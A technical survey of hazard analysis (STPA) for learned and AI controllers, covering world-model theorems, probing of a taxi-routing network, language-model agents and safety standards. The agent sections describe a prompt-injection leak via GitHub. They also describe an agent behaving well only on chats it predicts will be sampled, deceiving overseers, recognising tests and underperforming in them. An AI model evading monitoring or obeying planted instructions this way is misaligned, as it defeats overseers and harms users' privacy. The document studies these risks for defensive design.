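The team then trained the network a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. A network that had already learned Newton's law should need few examples. For our solar system, the team supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network predicted the rest poorly.

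They also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. They ran the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, a formula that does not depend on distance.

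The comparison put the network at somewhat of a disadvantage. A program that received the true masses recovered Newton's law, but the network had to work from positions, and a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit. A network can therefore predict orbits without representing that mass, although it needs the mass to calculate the force. The missing mass does not explain why the formula ignores distance, because the network could calculate distance from the positions.

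In another test, networks trained on the board game Othello had to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. They often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Thomas similarly merged rows of his train door table when a variable made no difference to the command. Merging is harmless unless the task changes so that the merged situations need different commands.

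These tests show what a network learns when it is given a new task, so they are more useful for assessing the risk of reusing or retraining a controller than for explaining why it gave a particular command.

### What a capable agent must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment behaves. It also proves that the agent's choices are enough to recover this knowledge, so an analyst would not need to see inside the controller.

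The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities stay the same over time, the agent can fully observe its state, and every state can be reached from every other. The last assumption matters for safety because it excludes irreversible losses, such as a death or a destroyed aircraft.

The agent receives a goal and picks its actions without randomness. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth, *n*. An agent counts as capable if, for every goal of depth up to *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. An agent with δ = 0 matches the best possible chance on every such goal. If δ = 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, a capable agent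 must succeed at least 40% of the time.

The theorem limits the error in what an analyst can recover:

> |P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to a particular next state, and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's choices. The limit on the error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable (smaller δ) or can handle longer goals (larger *n*), but halving it requires goals roughly four times as long. For a perfect agent and an event with a 50% chance, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 requires goals of about 5,000 steps.

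### Asking a robot about a sticky door

The procedure behind the proof offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot works in a building with a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. The analyst doesn't know this figure and wants to find out what the robot has learned about the door. The analyst sets a goal with two options, each starting with a different action so that the robot's choice is visible:

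- turn left, then push the door 10 times and have it open at most *k* times
- turn right, then push the door 10 times and have it open more than *k* times

The analyst repeats the question with increasing values of *k*. The robot never has to push the door, because its first action shows which option it has chosen.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | A perfect robot turns |
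|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The robot switches at *k* = 7. Subtracting a half and dividing by the number of pushes gives an estimate of (7 − 0.5) / 10 = 0.65, close to the true 0.7. Ten pushes correspond to a depth of 21, because each takes two steps and the opening turn takes one. At this depth, the theorem guarantees an error of at most about 0.14 for a perfect robot. A less reliable robot with δ = 0.4 could still turn right at *k* = 7 and switch at 8, which would make the estimate 0.75.

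Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals built from 50 repetitions, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. The procedure worked well on average even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. However, these agents planned with an explicit model built from experience. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover such a model from choices alone, but it does not show that a controller without an explicit model would develop one.

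For controllers that have no explicit model, *Inverting the Bellman Equation* extracts one from a network's estimates of future reward, the kind the learned emergency brake used. On Reacher, a standard simulated task with a robot arm, a controller trained only in the extracted model did almost as well as an optimal one on three new goals. Networks that performed better also held more accurate models. But an analyst would need access to the reward estimates, not just the commands.

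### Where the theorem stops

The theorem does not cover an agent that looks only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent's choices cannot be used to put limits on the probabilities in this case. A robot that only has to choose the door more likely to open on the next push needs to know which door is better, not how likely either is to open. It would choose the same door whether the chances were 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. A controller that reacts to the present reading, such as a simple emergency brake, may therefore work well without a model that this method could recover.

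Rare events are another gap, which is important for hazard analysis. Suppose the sticky door has a one-in-a-thousand chance of swinging back and hitting the robot. With 10 pushes, the theorem allows an error of about 0.01, ten times the accident's probability. A robot that considered the accident impossible would make the same bets as one that knew the risk. A perfect robot would not bet on at least one such accident until it had 693 pushes, which requires a goal of 1,387 steps.

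The theorem also can't identify the false belief that a loss scenario usually needs to explain an unsafe command, because it assumes that the agent is competent and shows only what the agent must therefore have got right. Richens and colleagues point out that if the analyst assumes instead that the agent acts almost as well as possible *according to its own model*, the same procedure recovers that model, including its errors. But this requires assuming that a model exists and that the agent follows it consistently, which is much of what the analyst wanted to find out.

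*World Models in Pieces* (2026) finds that where an agent is not competent, more than one model of the environment can account for the same behaviour, so watching its actions cannot show which model is right. Guarantees are possible only for transitions where the agent is close to optimal, but an analyst investigating unsafe commands will probably be most interested in the other transitions.

Some of the original assumptions are unnecessary. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and cannot observe everything, provided that δ is below one half. It also needs only goals with two alternative sequences, rather than the original goals, which combine a great many. But the proof defines success by the true state of the world, even if the agent can't observe it. If goals refer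 only to what the agent observes, an agent can achieve them perfectly without knowing the underlying world. Cifuentes adds that penalising slow solutions might make the result false. The delivery drone detected trees only through its lidar, so an analyst could not assume that the theorem covers it.

In practice, the procedure also needs a controller that accepts arbitrary goals, but the learned controllers in the wingman, the drone and the insulin pump each have one fixed job. An insulin controller, for example, can't be given the goal of betting on whether glucose will fall more than six times in ten.

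### Opening the taxi network

An analyst with access to the network can look for beliefs in its activations, the numbers its layers calculate, instead of using bets. Beckmann and colleagues did this with the random-walk taxi network. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activations over many rides that passed through it. To read the taxi's position during a new ride, they picked the intersection whose average best matched the current activations. For 99.6% of intersections, this gave the right answer at least 90% of the time.

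They also found that the network represented the streets. When they inserted the pattern for an intersection and then gave the network a legal move, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew more than any of the other 4,515 in 76.6% of cases and was among the top five in 93.3%. The network also encoded the direction to the destination, in what the researchers call a goal compass. When they removed the compass, over 99% of moves remained legal, but on the longest journeys the share of taxis that reached their destination fell from 94% to 23%.

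The network had trouble keeping track of its current intersection. It stores the patterns for thousands of intersections in a small space, so they overlap, and if the signal for the current intersection weakens, another can become stronger. This happened mostly on long rides that were still far from their destination. The shortest route for a journey in the 2024 map test was typically 32 moves, compared with 9 in training. Positions at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 from the destination made up 5.4% of the test, but 57.4% of the rides that left the map did so at these positions.

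When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct intersection throughout each ride, the share of rides that stayed on real streets rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. This supports their explanation, though 2.7% of rides still left real streets.

### Right moves from a wrong position

The network sometimes represented the wrong intersection and still gave a legal direction. It tends to represent intersections with the same legal moves similarly, so when it mistakes one intersection for another, the same turns are usually possible at both. It can then use its record of earlier positions to recover. Vafa and colleagues had treated this kind of grouping in Othello as a sign that networks had not learned the board. In the taxi network, the grouping exists alongside an accurate map and makes many errors harmless.

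| Strongest position in the network | Legal move | Illegal move |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Normal driving | The right intersection is strongest, but signals from others still produce a wrong turn (24% of illegal moves) |
| Wrong | The two intersections allow the same turn, and the network can recover | The mistaken intersection allows a turn that the real one does not (25% of illegal moves) |

Most of the remaining illegal moves happened when the position signal had broken down more completely or when the network had begun to abandon a distant destination.

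A tester who counts only illegal moves would miss the harmless errors about position, which might later become harmful. If the city closed a street at one of two similar intersections, a taxi that confused them could try to enter the closed street. Reading the strongest position would not be enough either, because about a quarter of the illegal moves happened while that position was correct.

### Information that the network may not use

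Finding information in a network does not prove that the information affects the output. Vafa and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that activations may contain several descriptions of the same situation, and that reading them does not show which one the network uses.

In the taxi network, for example, Beckmann and colleagues could predict an intersection's latitude and longitude very accurately from its pattern, but they do not show that the network uses these coordinates to drive. The same method recovered about half of the variation in latitude from an untrained network. Some of the information found this way may therefore come from the method or the input rather than from learning.

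The usual test is to change the information and see whether the behaviour changes too. When a taxi was one move from its destination, Beckmann and colleagues replaced the network's pattern for its position with the pattern for another intersection, also one move away but in a different direction. In 200 such cases, the network gave the move that suited the false position 93% of the time. It never gave that move without the change, and gave it only 8% of the time when the researchers used the patterns of random intersections. The position pattern therefore helps determine the directions the network gives.

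Similar edits work on a controller that plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes what looked like plans inside an agent trained by trial and error on box-pushing puzzles. Altering them made the agent form and carry out worse plans.

An analyst would need the same kind of evidence for the imagined neural-network version of the Mars lander's software. However, gathering that evidence took a great deal of preparation. The taxi researchers had a complete map to check against and could simulate as many rides as they wanted, but nobody has a complete list of the situations a car could meet on a public road.

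### Writing the loss scenario

Suppose a driverless taxi followed the network's directions. An unsafe control action might be a "north" command when no street leads north. An analyst can now complete Thomas's template, "Controller incorrectly believes A because …", for the random-walk network, which represents the taxi at the wrong intersection because the ride has been long and the destination is still far away. A designer could supply the taxi's position from a satellite receiver, train the network on longer journeys or limit the length of trips.

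The network trained on shortest paths may need a different scenario. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7% of its intersections and recovered the correct next intersection in only 23.5% of cases. It may lack much of the map, although it could also encode the streets in a form that their methods do not detect. If the streets are missing, a better position signal would help little, and the designer should start with the training routes. Both networks give almost perfect directions on ordinary journeys, so an analyst who saw only those directions would have no reason to choose different remedies.

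## Language-model agents: hazard analysis where the task itself is open-ended

The taxi networks had one task, and their only outputs were compass directions. A language-model agent is a program built around a model that generates text, with tools that let it send emails, edit files or use a web browser. To list its unsafe control actions, an analyst has to know which commands it can give and in what situations it might give them, but neither the commands nor the situations are fixed, because the user can ask for almost anything.

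### Commands made of text

Autobrake can either brake or not brake, while an agent's "send email" command covers every email it could write. Whether an email is dangerous depends mostly on its contents. An analyst can still list "send email" as a single control action, but must then describe what makes an email unsafe.

The list of commands also keeps growing. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 tools that developers created for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Tools that change something, instead of only reading or analysing data, rose from 27% to 65% of use over that period, as estimated from downloads. The growth came mainly from general-purpose tools for operating a computer or a browser. With such a tool, the single command "click the mouse" can buy a ticket, delete a file or approve a payment. The analyst has few commands to list for these tools,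 but the difficulty is in identifying the contexts in which each command is unsafe.

By February 2026, developers were creating 62% of new tool packages for agents with AI assistance, up from 6% in January 2025. An agent may therefore gain new commands soon after analysts finish the hazard analysis.

The contexts are hard to list because the controlled process may be a whole company or the open internet. Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, note that engineers can check a deterministic controller by examining every pair of state and action. That would be easy for the 48 pairs in the platform door example, but not for an agent. A small change in the wording of a request can greatly change what the agent does, so a safe result in one context is weak evidence of safety in a similar one. An agent also reads its own earlier output, so it may reject a forbidden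 action, then rephrase it several times and end up taking it.

Individually harmless actions can also cause harm in combination, as both Bellay and colleagues and *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) point out. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case on the software-sharing site GitHub in which planted instructions led an agent to read private files and then publish their contents. Reading a file and publishing text are both ordinary actions, so an analyst who considers one command at a time will catch the leak only if the context includes what the agent has already read.

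Many developers respond by narrowing the task. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of 35 people who build agent products, found that one had replaced a flexible agent with a fixed workflow and nine had restricted the data and tools their agents could use.

### A calendar agent with three tools

Doshi and colleagues also choose a narrow agent, because they think precise safety requirements are hard to write for a general-purpose one. Their agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar and has three tools for listing events, updating an event and sending an email. In their example, the user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. Without any attack or tool failure, the agent moves the meeting and tells a colleague why.

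To find such problems in advance, the team adapts STPA. They name the people the agent affects, ask what each person values, and treat the opposite as a loss. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. The other people at the meeting value prompt news of changes, so a delay is a loss. The team turns these into two rules, which a separate program would check before each use of a tool:

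- block any email that contains information private from its recipient
- after every change to an event, require one email to each person attending

The first rule covers free text without listing every possible email. Each piece of data carries a label, such as "private" or "public", and the checking program tracks the label from the calendar to the email. The label is a variable in the program's process model, and it can be wrong. For example, somebody might label "lunch with Sam" as public although Sam is a recruiter from a rival company. If the label is "unsure", the program can ask the user.

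The team also suggests a stricter option, which blocks emails after the agent has listed the user's events. Thomas's check for conflicts, from the train-door example, reveals a problem with this option. The agent will normally list the events to find a clash, and it must email the attendees once it has moved a meeting. If the block covers all later emails, the agent cannot obey both the block and the requirement to email attendees. A more flexible option in the same work avoids this conflict by hiding unrelated events from the agent before it writes the email.

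Doshi and colleagues tested their approach in a formal model, using software that searches every sequence of steps up to a limited length. The software quickly found leaks when the model lacked the rules but found none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people under the rules. The result depends on the labels being correct, and the team left building a working version for real agents for future work.

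*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) contrasts rules of this kind, which depend on hazards listed during design, with its own approach of checking each proposed action against policies and the system's live state. Live information helps when conditions change, but people still have to write the policies, just as they have to write Harel's scenarios.

### Watching chats for bomb threats

An analyst can also analyse the commands that people give to an agent instead of listing the agent's own commands. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) do this in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. STAMP is Leveson's theory of accidents, on which STPA rests. In their hypothetical example, a national intelligence agency has legal access to the group chats of terrorism suspects and uses an AI agent to look for bomb plots. The agent can also consult the internet, news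 feeds and other intelligence, which helps it recognise euphemisms.

The analysis has one loss and one hazard:

- L-1: a bomb explodes in a crowded area
- H-1: a bombing threat goes unidentified

The agency can influence H-1, as a hazard requires, even though it cannot control whether people plan attacks.

| Part of the control structure | In the chat-monitoring system |
|---|---|
| Controller | Staff who oversee the system |
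| Controlled process | The AI agent, and the intelligence officers who receive its flags |
| Control actions | Update the agent, change its sensitivity to certain terms, add or exclude terms, add a further check on flagged chats, take the agent out of service |
| Feedback | Samples of flagged and unflagged chats, and news of threats from other sources |

Because the AI is part of the controlled process, the list of control actions is short even though the chats could be about anything. Barrett and colleagues give one unsafe control action of each type:

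- **Not providing:** staff do not withdraw or modify an inadequate agent.
- **Providing:** staff update the agent unnecessarily, which may cause errors elsewhere.
- **Too late:** staff withdraw or modify an inadequate agent too late.
- **Wrong duration:** staff withdraw the agent, then believe it is safe and put it back into service.

The last entry includes a belief, which the Handbook excludes from a UCA because it is a cause. A corrected version would give the true state:

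> Oversight staff return the AI agent to service while it still misses bomb threats [H-1]

"Inadequate" and "unnecessarily" are also too vague to help a designer. An analyst could replace "an inadequate agent" with a more specific context, such as an agent that does not recognise the suspects' new code words.

H-1 would occur most directly if the agent failed to flag a chat in which people are planning an attack. Barrett and colleagues include this failure only among the causes, not in the list of unsafe control actions, because they limit their study to human controllers.

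The list of losses also omits harm to people who are wrongly flagged. The staff are supposed to limit false alarms, and one scenario mentions the people affected by false alarms, but L-1 covers only explosions. A change that made the agent flag thousands of innocent people would therefore count as unsafe only if the extra flags hid a real threat.

### How the monitoring could fail

Some loss scenarios start with the staff. They may be unable to specify what good monitoring looks like, or may miscalculate the agent's error rate from their samples. They may also depend on the agent so heavily that they keep using it despite repeated mistakes. Even a correct update can come too late if the suspects change their code words during lengthy approval and testing.

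Other scenarios start with the agent. If its developers trained it to give privacy a high priority, it may not flag a chat when doing so would identify the people involved. In another scenario, the agent finds patterns that indicate bomb plots better than the staff's chosen terms do, and it stops flagging some of those terms. The staff notice and order it to flag them again, which makes the monitoring worse. The feedback they receive is accurate, but they don't know why the agent's behaviour changed.

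The agent might also be able to predict which chats the staff will sample, and follow its instructions only in those. This scenario is useful because it suggests keeping the sampling method secret from the agent. A scenario in which the agent simply has different goals gives a designer much less guidance on what to fix.

Random samples can be weak feedback even when the agent does nothing to mislead anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five of 100,000 unflagged chats contain a threat and the staff read 1,000 chosen at random. They would have only about a 5% chance of seeing any of the five (1 − 0.99⁵). They would learn very little from finding no threats in the sample, so they would depend heavily on other sources to learn of them.

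### What the staff need to know about the agent

In this example, people hold the process model, and it describes an AI. Barrett and colleagues list seven things about an AI that its controllers may misunderstand or not know. The table shows how each applies to the chat monitor.

| Factor | What the staff may have wrong or not know |
|---|---|
| Goals | Training may have rewarded flagging certain terms, when the agency wanted the agent to find plots |
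| Capabilities | The agent may understand coded language better or worse than they assume |
| History of behaviour | It may have missed similar threats before |
| Situational awareness | It may be able to tell when somebody is testing or checking it |
| Change over time | An update, or learning during use, may have made their experience of it out of date |
| Distribution shift | Suspects may now write differently from the people in its training data |
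| Deception | Its flags and explanations may give a false picture of what it is doing |

Barrett and colleagues derive six general scenarios from these factors, two of which concern goals. In the first, the developers rewarded the wrong thing, which researchers call outer misalignment. In the second, called inner misalignment, the reward was right but the network learned a different goal that produced the same results in testing. In a third scenario, the AI recognises that it is being tested and behaves well until it is in use. The controllers may also underestimate the AI and rely on safeguards that are too weak, or overestimate it and give it work it cannot do. Finally, they may not notice that conditions have changed since training.

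These factors are harder to monitor than the variables in the earlier cases, because no instrument directly measures an AI's goals the way a sensor detects whether a train is moving. Methods for working out what a network represents might eventually provide some of this feedback, though Barrett and colleagues consider them better suited to development than to operation.

The factors also overlap, since an AI that can recognise a test is better able to deceive the people running it. The list, which the team offers as examples, has no separate entry for the agent's current tools and permissions. An analyst should add one, because new tools appear so quickly.

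### Safeguards set for a weaker system

A false assumption about an AI can persist in an organisation's settings and procedures even if nobody there believes it. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examine a generic AI company that uses a coding agent on its own software. They reconstruct the company from public documents.

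In the control structure, a safety and security team can shut down the agent or replace its output with that of a more trusted model. Software engineers can instruct the agent, change its permissions or shut it down. The agent is also a controller because it acts on the company's code, so the analysis lists its actions too. One of its unsafe control actions is running commands that go beyond its assigned task. Such commands can do almost anything on a computer, so this entry is too broad to identify any particular danger.

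The fourth of their eight hazards concerns the company's picture of the AI:

- H-4: the safeguards do not match the deployed model's actual capabilities or autonomy

The losses they focus on are the theft or leak of the company's secrets and the loss of human control over its code and infrastructure. They derive two constraints from H-4, one to prevent the mismatch and one to deal with it if it happens:

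- SC-4a: the safeguards must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy
- SC-4b: if the model exceeds the safeguards, the system must detect this and either strengthen them or restrict the model to what they can handle

A third constraint covers what to do after a loss, including halting the model and checking everything it did.

The company can violate SC-4a overnight by replacing the model. The engineers may know that the new model is more capable, but the monitoring software still has settings that suited the old one. Like the tuned constants in an industrial controller, these settings amount to assumptions about the process. The mismatch can also develop over months, as people grant exceptions to the permissions and delete alerts that have never caught anything, while reviewers have more and more code to check.

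Autonomy affects how much an agent can do before anyone intervenes. Public documents describe a delay of about 30 minutes before a person reviews a suspicious interaction. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds (an invented rate) would take 180 actions in that time. One unsafe control action in the study is the safety team shutting down the agent only after it has produced harmful output. This can happen even if the monitor detects the problem and everyone follows the procedure.

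SC-4b is difficult to meet because the company has to discover that the model exceeds the safeguards, preferably before an incident. The obvious way to do so is to test the model, but Barrett and colleagues warn that a model may perform below its real ability in tests.

Somebody also needs the authority to restrict the model. Carlucci and colleagues applied STECA, Fleming's method for analysing early design documents, to AI companies' published safety policies and to current law. They found a named role that can authorise the temporary use of a model before a full audit, but none that can cut back its use. They stress that companies may have such a person without saying so publicly. If a company does not, an engineer could detect the mismatch but find nobody with the authority to act on it.

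### Worked examples and one wargame

Neither study tests whether STPA finds the hazards that matter. Barrett and colleagues applied their own framework to a case they invented and did not compare the framework with other methods. They report that it was straightforward to use. Carlucci and colleagues say they have not confirmed that the hazards they identified occur in practice, which would require a company's internal data. They also say that testing the model alone would not have produced their findings. That is very plausible for a finding about who has authority to restrict a model, but they did not run both kinds of analysis on the same system.

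Reports of real incidents in which agents got around restrictions helped the second study's team decide which safeguards to assume. This is different from checking the finished list of unsafe control actions against incidents, which may also be possible. According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI reported about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts from its internal coding agents over five months. Analysts who had not seen the alerts could list unsafe control actions, and others could count how many of the alerts the list covered.

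The wargame in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) comes closer to a test. Two teams used STPA-Sec, a version of the method that also covers deliberate attacks, to analyse a swarm of surveillance drones that one person supervises through an AI agent. The defending team knew the design, while the attacking team knew only part of it.

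Both teams named the same four losses and most of the same hazards, although the defenders missed the possibility that a drone could become uncontrollable. The attackers correctly worked out the system's main responsibilities. But they then devised 21 attack scenarios, only 10 of which the defenders had anticipated. Walsh and colleagues judged 20 of the 21 relevant and 10 at least partly successful.

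The result fits the earlier cases, in which outsiders could identify hazards but had more trouble with causes. But here even the team that knew the design missed about half of the other team's scenarios. The exercise involved only one pair of teams, and the attackers were trying to get past the defences, so two ordinary teams of analysts might agree more.

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would probably draw a different control structure and find different hazards from the same documents. They also had a language model draft about 250 loss scenarios, which a second copy grouped into some 30 general types. The team checked the results but warns that this kind of help can skew which scenarios people consider. Reviewers can remove a bad scenario from a draft more easily than they can notice a missing one. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool of this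 kind and finds further hazards, such as a tampered system description that steers the analysis.

An analysis can also go badly wrong because the analysts have not learned the method. In *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, Thomas and Young (2026) audited a government-funded project that had spent years applying STPA to an important information system, though not an AI agent. The engineers were talented but had no formal STPA training and no experienced facilitator. Of 70 items on a checklist based on a new industry standard, 57 scored zero, although the team could not have followed the standard from the start because it appeared only in March 2025. The auditors found that the team had used STPA's terms while leaving out most of the required work. They helped develop STPA and its security version, so they might be slower than others to blame the method.

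A manager who saw only the finished tables might miss such omissions. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which examines whether STAMP is also useful for AI, warns that as the analysis becomes more detailed, people may more easily mistake passing it for being safe.

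## Standards and guides: what an analyst is told to do about an opaque controller

In March 2025, SAE International, a standards organisation, issued an official description of a complete STPA, which allowed Thomas and Young to score a government project item by item. Other standards cover AI in vehicles and machinery but mostly let engineers choose the hazard analysis. When nobody can read the controller's process model, engineers are mostly expected to provide other evidence, such as test results, checks on the training data or a separate device that can overrule the controller.

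### SAE's two documents on STPA

SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), or J3307, specifies the terms, steps, order of work and deliverables that an analysis must include. Its companion, SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023), or J3187, describes how to do the work. The MIT STAMP Workshop slides *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025) label J3307 the "what" and J3187 the "how".

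*Learnings from Creation of SAE J3307* (Vernacchia, 2025) explains why SAE has two documents on STPA. The task force Vernacchia chairs set out in 2018 to write a standard, but its members did not know how SAE distinguishes a standard from a recommended practice. They published their material as J3187 and then wrote J3307, using as a template SAE's standard for failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an older method that examines how each part could fail. The members came from carmakers, Boeing, Waymo, the FAA and elsewhere, and about 95% of them already practised STPA.

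Neither document is binding by itself, but a customer can write J3307 into a contract, and SAE expects companies to use it to show that they comply with regulations. Thomas and Young report that some government bodies, large organisations and supply chains now require STPA.

SAE intends J3307 for a very wide range of systems, including Google Maps, where the controlled process is a virtual map. SAE mentions no separate rules for learned controllers in its description of the standard, and none of the five appendices listed in the workshop slides has AI in its title. In September 2025 the task force was writing further appendices to J3187, on security engineering and medical devices.

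### Road vehicles: hazards without a fault

The ISO standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards that can arise when nothing in a car has broken. ISO attributes them to two kinds of insufficiency. The specification may leave something out, as when Uber's software had no goal for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Or a component may not perform well enough, as when a camera system fails to recognise a person in fog.

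ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers deal with known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting where the car may drive. They look for unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis, simulation and road tests, and then have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

A hazard analysis can turn an unknown scenario into a known one. Smoke in a stopped train is an unknown hazardous scenario to an engineer whose train door table has no variable for an emergency. In September 2023, SAE International added an appendix to J3187 on using STPA in this kind of evaluation. A second edition of ISO 21448 was still a working draft in July 2026, according to ISO.

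ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI components in vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for the AI component and build an argument that the component meets them, using test results and evidence about the data.

### When training data replaces the specification

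Outside road vehicles, the main document on AI in safety functions is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). A safety function keeps equipment in a safe state, for instance by shutting down a machine when somebody reaches into it. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it provides information but doesn't set requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the text under the title *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

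Engineers normally give each identified risk its own safeguard, which they can explain and test separately. TR 5469 gives two reasons this is difficult with a trained network. The training data replaces a written specification, so engineers may not be able to trace a behaviour to an individual statement. Data added to reduce one risk can also change how the network handles other risks. For example, adding thousands of pictures of cyclists may make the network worse at recognising pedestrians.

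Writing the specification by hand is not easy either. Even for a requirement that sounds clear, such as detecting all pedestrians, somebody has to list every kind of pedestrian, including a person in a wheelchair.

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review it under existing safety standards, as with a simple formula whose constants they set by hand.
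- Class II: existing standards cover it only in part, but additional methods can fill the gap.
- Class III: no known set of methods reduces the risk enough.

Deep-learning models usually belong in Class II or III. In theory, a network would move to Class I if people could fully explain its behaviour.

Engineers can use any class of AI technology if the AI is not part of a safety function and is separated well enough that it cannot affect one. An engineer who cannot justify a network as a safety device may therefore be able to keep it and give the safety function to something else, much as the wingman's designers put a filter between their network and the aircraft.

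For a network that does perform a safety function, engineers can look for indirect evidence in the way they built it. TR 5469 links the training and test data to the hazard analysis through four questions:

1. Do the data include every safety-relevant scenario from the analysis?
2. Do the test data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause each risk?
3. Are there enough data, and are they diverse enough?
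4. Does the network give stable results when an input changes in ways that should not matter?

STPA could supply the scenarios. If an unsafe control action (UCA) is that a car does not brake for a person crossing away from a crosswalk, developers can check the data for pictures of people doing this at night, in rain and with a bicycle. But if the analysts never thought of such a crossing, the check will not show that those pictures are missing. TR 5469 also suggests including rare but serious events in the data more often than they occur in reality, in proportion to their risk.

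The remaining suggestions are safeguards around the network, such as a conventional backup, a supervisor that limits its commands, and several networks trained in different ways. ISO and IEC warn that simple limits can be so tight that the network only reproduces the limiter's behaviour, which defeats the purpose of using a network. A human supervisor can also make things worse. In their example, a driver who doesn't know there is black ice can't see why the car is going so slowly and takes over.

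TR 5469's list of abbreviations includes FMEA and HAZOP (a method that uses guide words to find deviations from a design) but not STPA.

ISO and IEC are replacing TR 5469 with a series called TS 22440. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as a set of requirements for use alongside existing safety standards. Part 3 (*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*) contains examples and was a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

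### Arguing that the whole product is safe

UL 4600 covers autonomous products such as driverless cars. The US safety organisation UL first published it in 2020 and issued a third edition in 2023. Philip Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, was its principal author. The developer writes a safety case, a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, and independent assessors examine it. The developer can choose which hazard analysis to use but has to address the weaknesses of learned components. After release, the developer tracks measurements that could show that an assumption in the safety case is false.

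The University of York's 2021 guidance, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), concentrates on the learned component. It assumes that engineers have already analysed the hazards of the whole system, perhaps with STPA. They translate the resulting safety requirements into measurable ones, such as how accurately a network must locate a pedestrian and in what weather. They then build an argument covering data, training, tests and installation.

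| Document | Does it call for STPA? | Missing or unreadable process model | Evidence | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE J3187 | Yes, it explains how to do it | No separate rules in its stated scope | The analysis itself | No, recommended practice |
| SAE J3307 | Yes, it sets out what is required | No separate rules in its stated scope | Completed steps and deliverables | If a contract or regulator requires it |
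| ISO 21448 | Not required | A gap in the specification counts as a source of hazards | Analysis, simulation and road tests | If a contract or regulator requires it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Not required | Covers unsafe outputs from AI components | Safety argument, data and tests | If a contract or regulator requires it |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Not required | Discusses both at length | Checks on data, tests, supervisors and backups | No, information only |
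| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Not settled in the April 2026 draft stage | Same subject as TR 5469 | To follow from the final requirements | Not while in draft |
| UL 4600 | Developer chooses the method | Developer must address it in the safety case | Safety case, independent assessment and field data | If a contract or regulator requires it |
| AMLAS | Starts from a finished hazard analysis | Relies on measured performance | Argument about data, training and tests | No, guidance |

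### PHASE: three systems and a wider boundary

These documents still leave an analyst to decide how to draw a control structure for a trained model. In *From Silos to Systems*, Shalaleh Rismani, Roel Dobbe and AJung Moon tried STPA on three AI systems and used the experience to develop a guideline called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE).

| System | Type of AI | Who makes the final decision |
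|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis, a dangerous illness, in premature babies | Linear regression, a simple statistical formula | A clinician |
| Personalised insulin dosing | Reinforcement learning | The AI |
| Pictures for planning a video | Text-to-image model | An artist |

In step one, PHASE broadens the list of losses. Rismani's team included a patient's comfort and autonomy in the insulin analysis, and privacy in the sepsis analysis. They also drew the system's boundary around the people and processes that produce and use the model. Developers had told the team that they could choose the data and the design but had little control over what the model learned.

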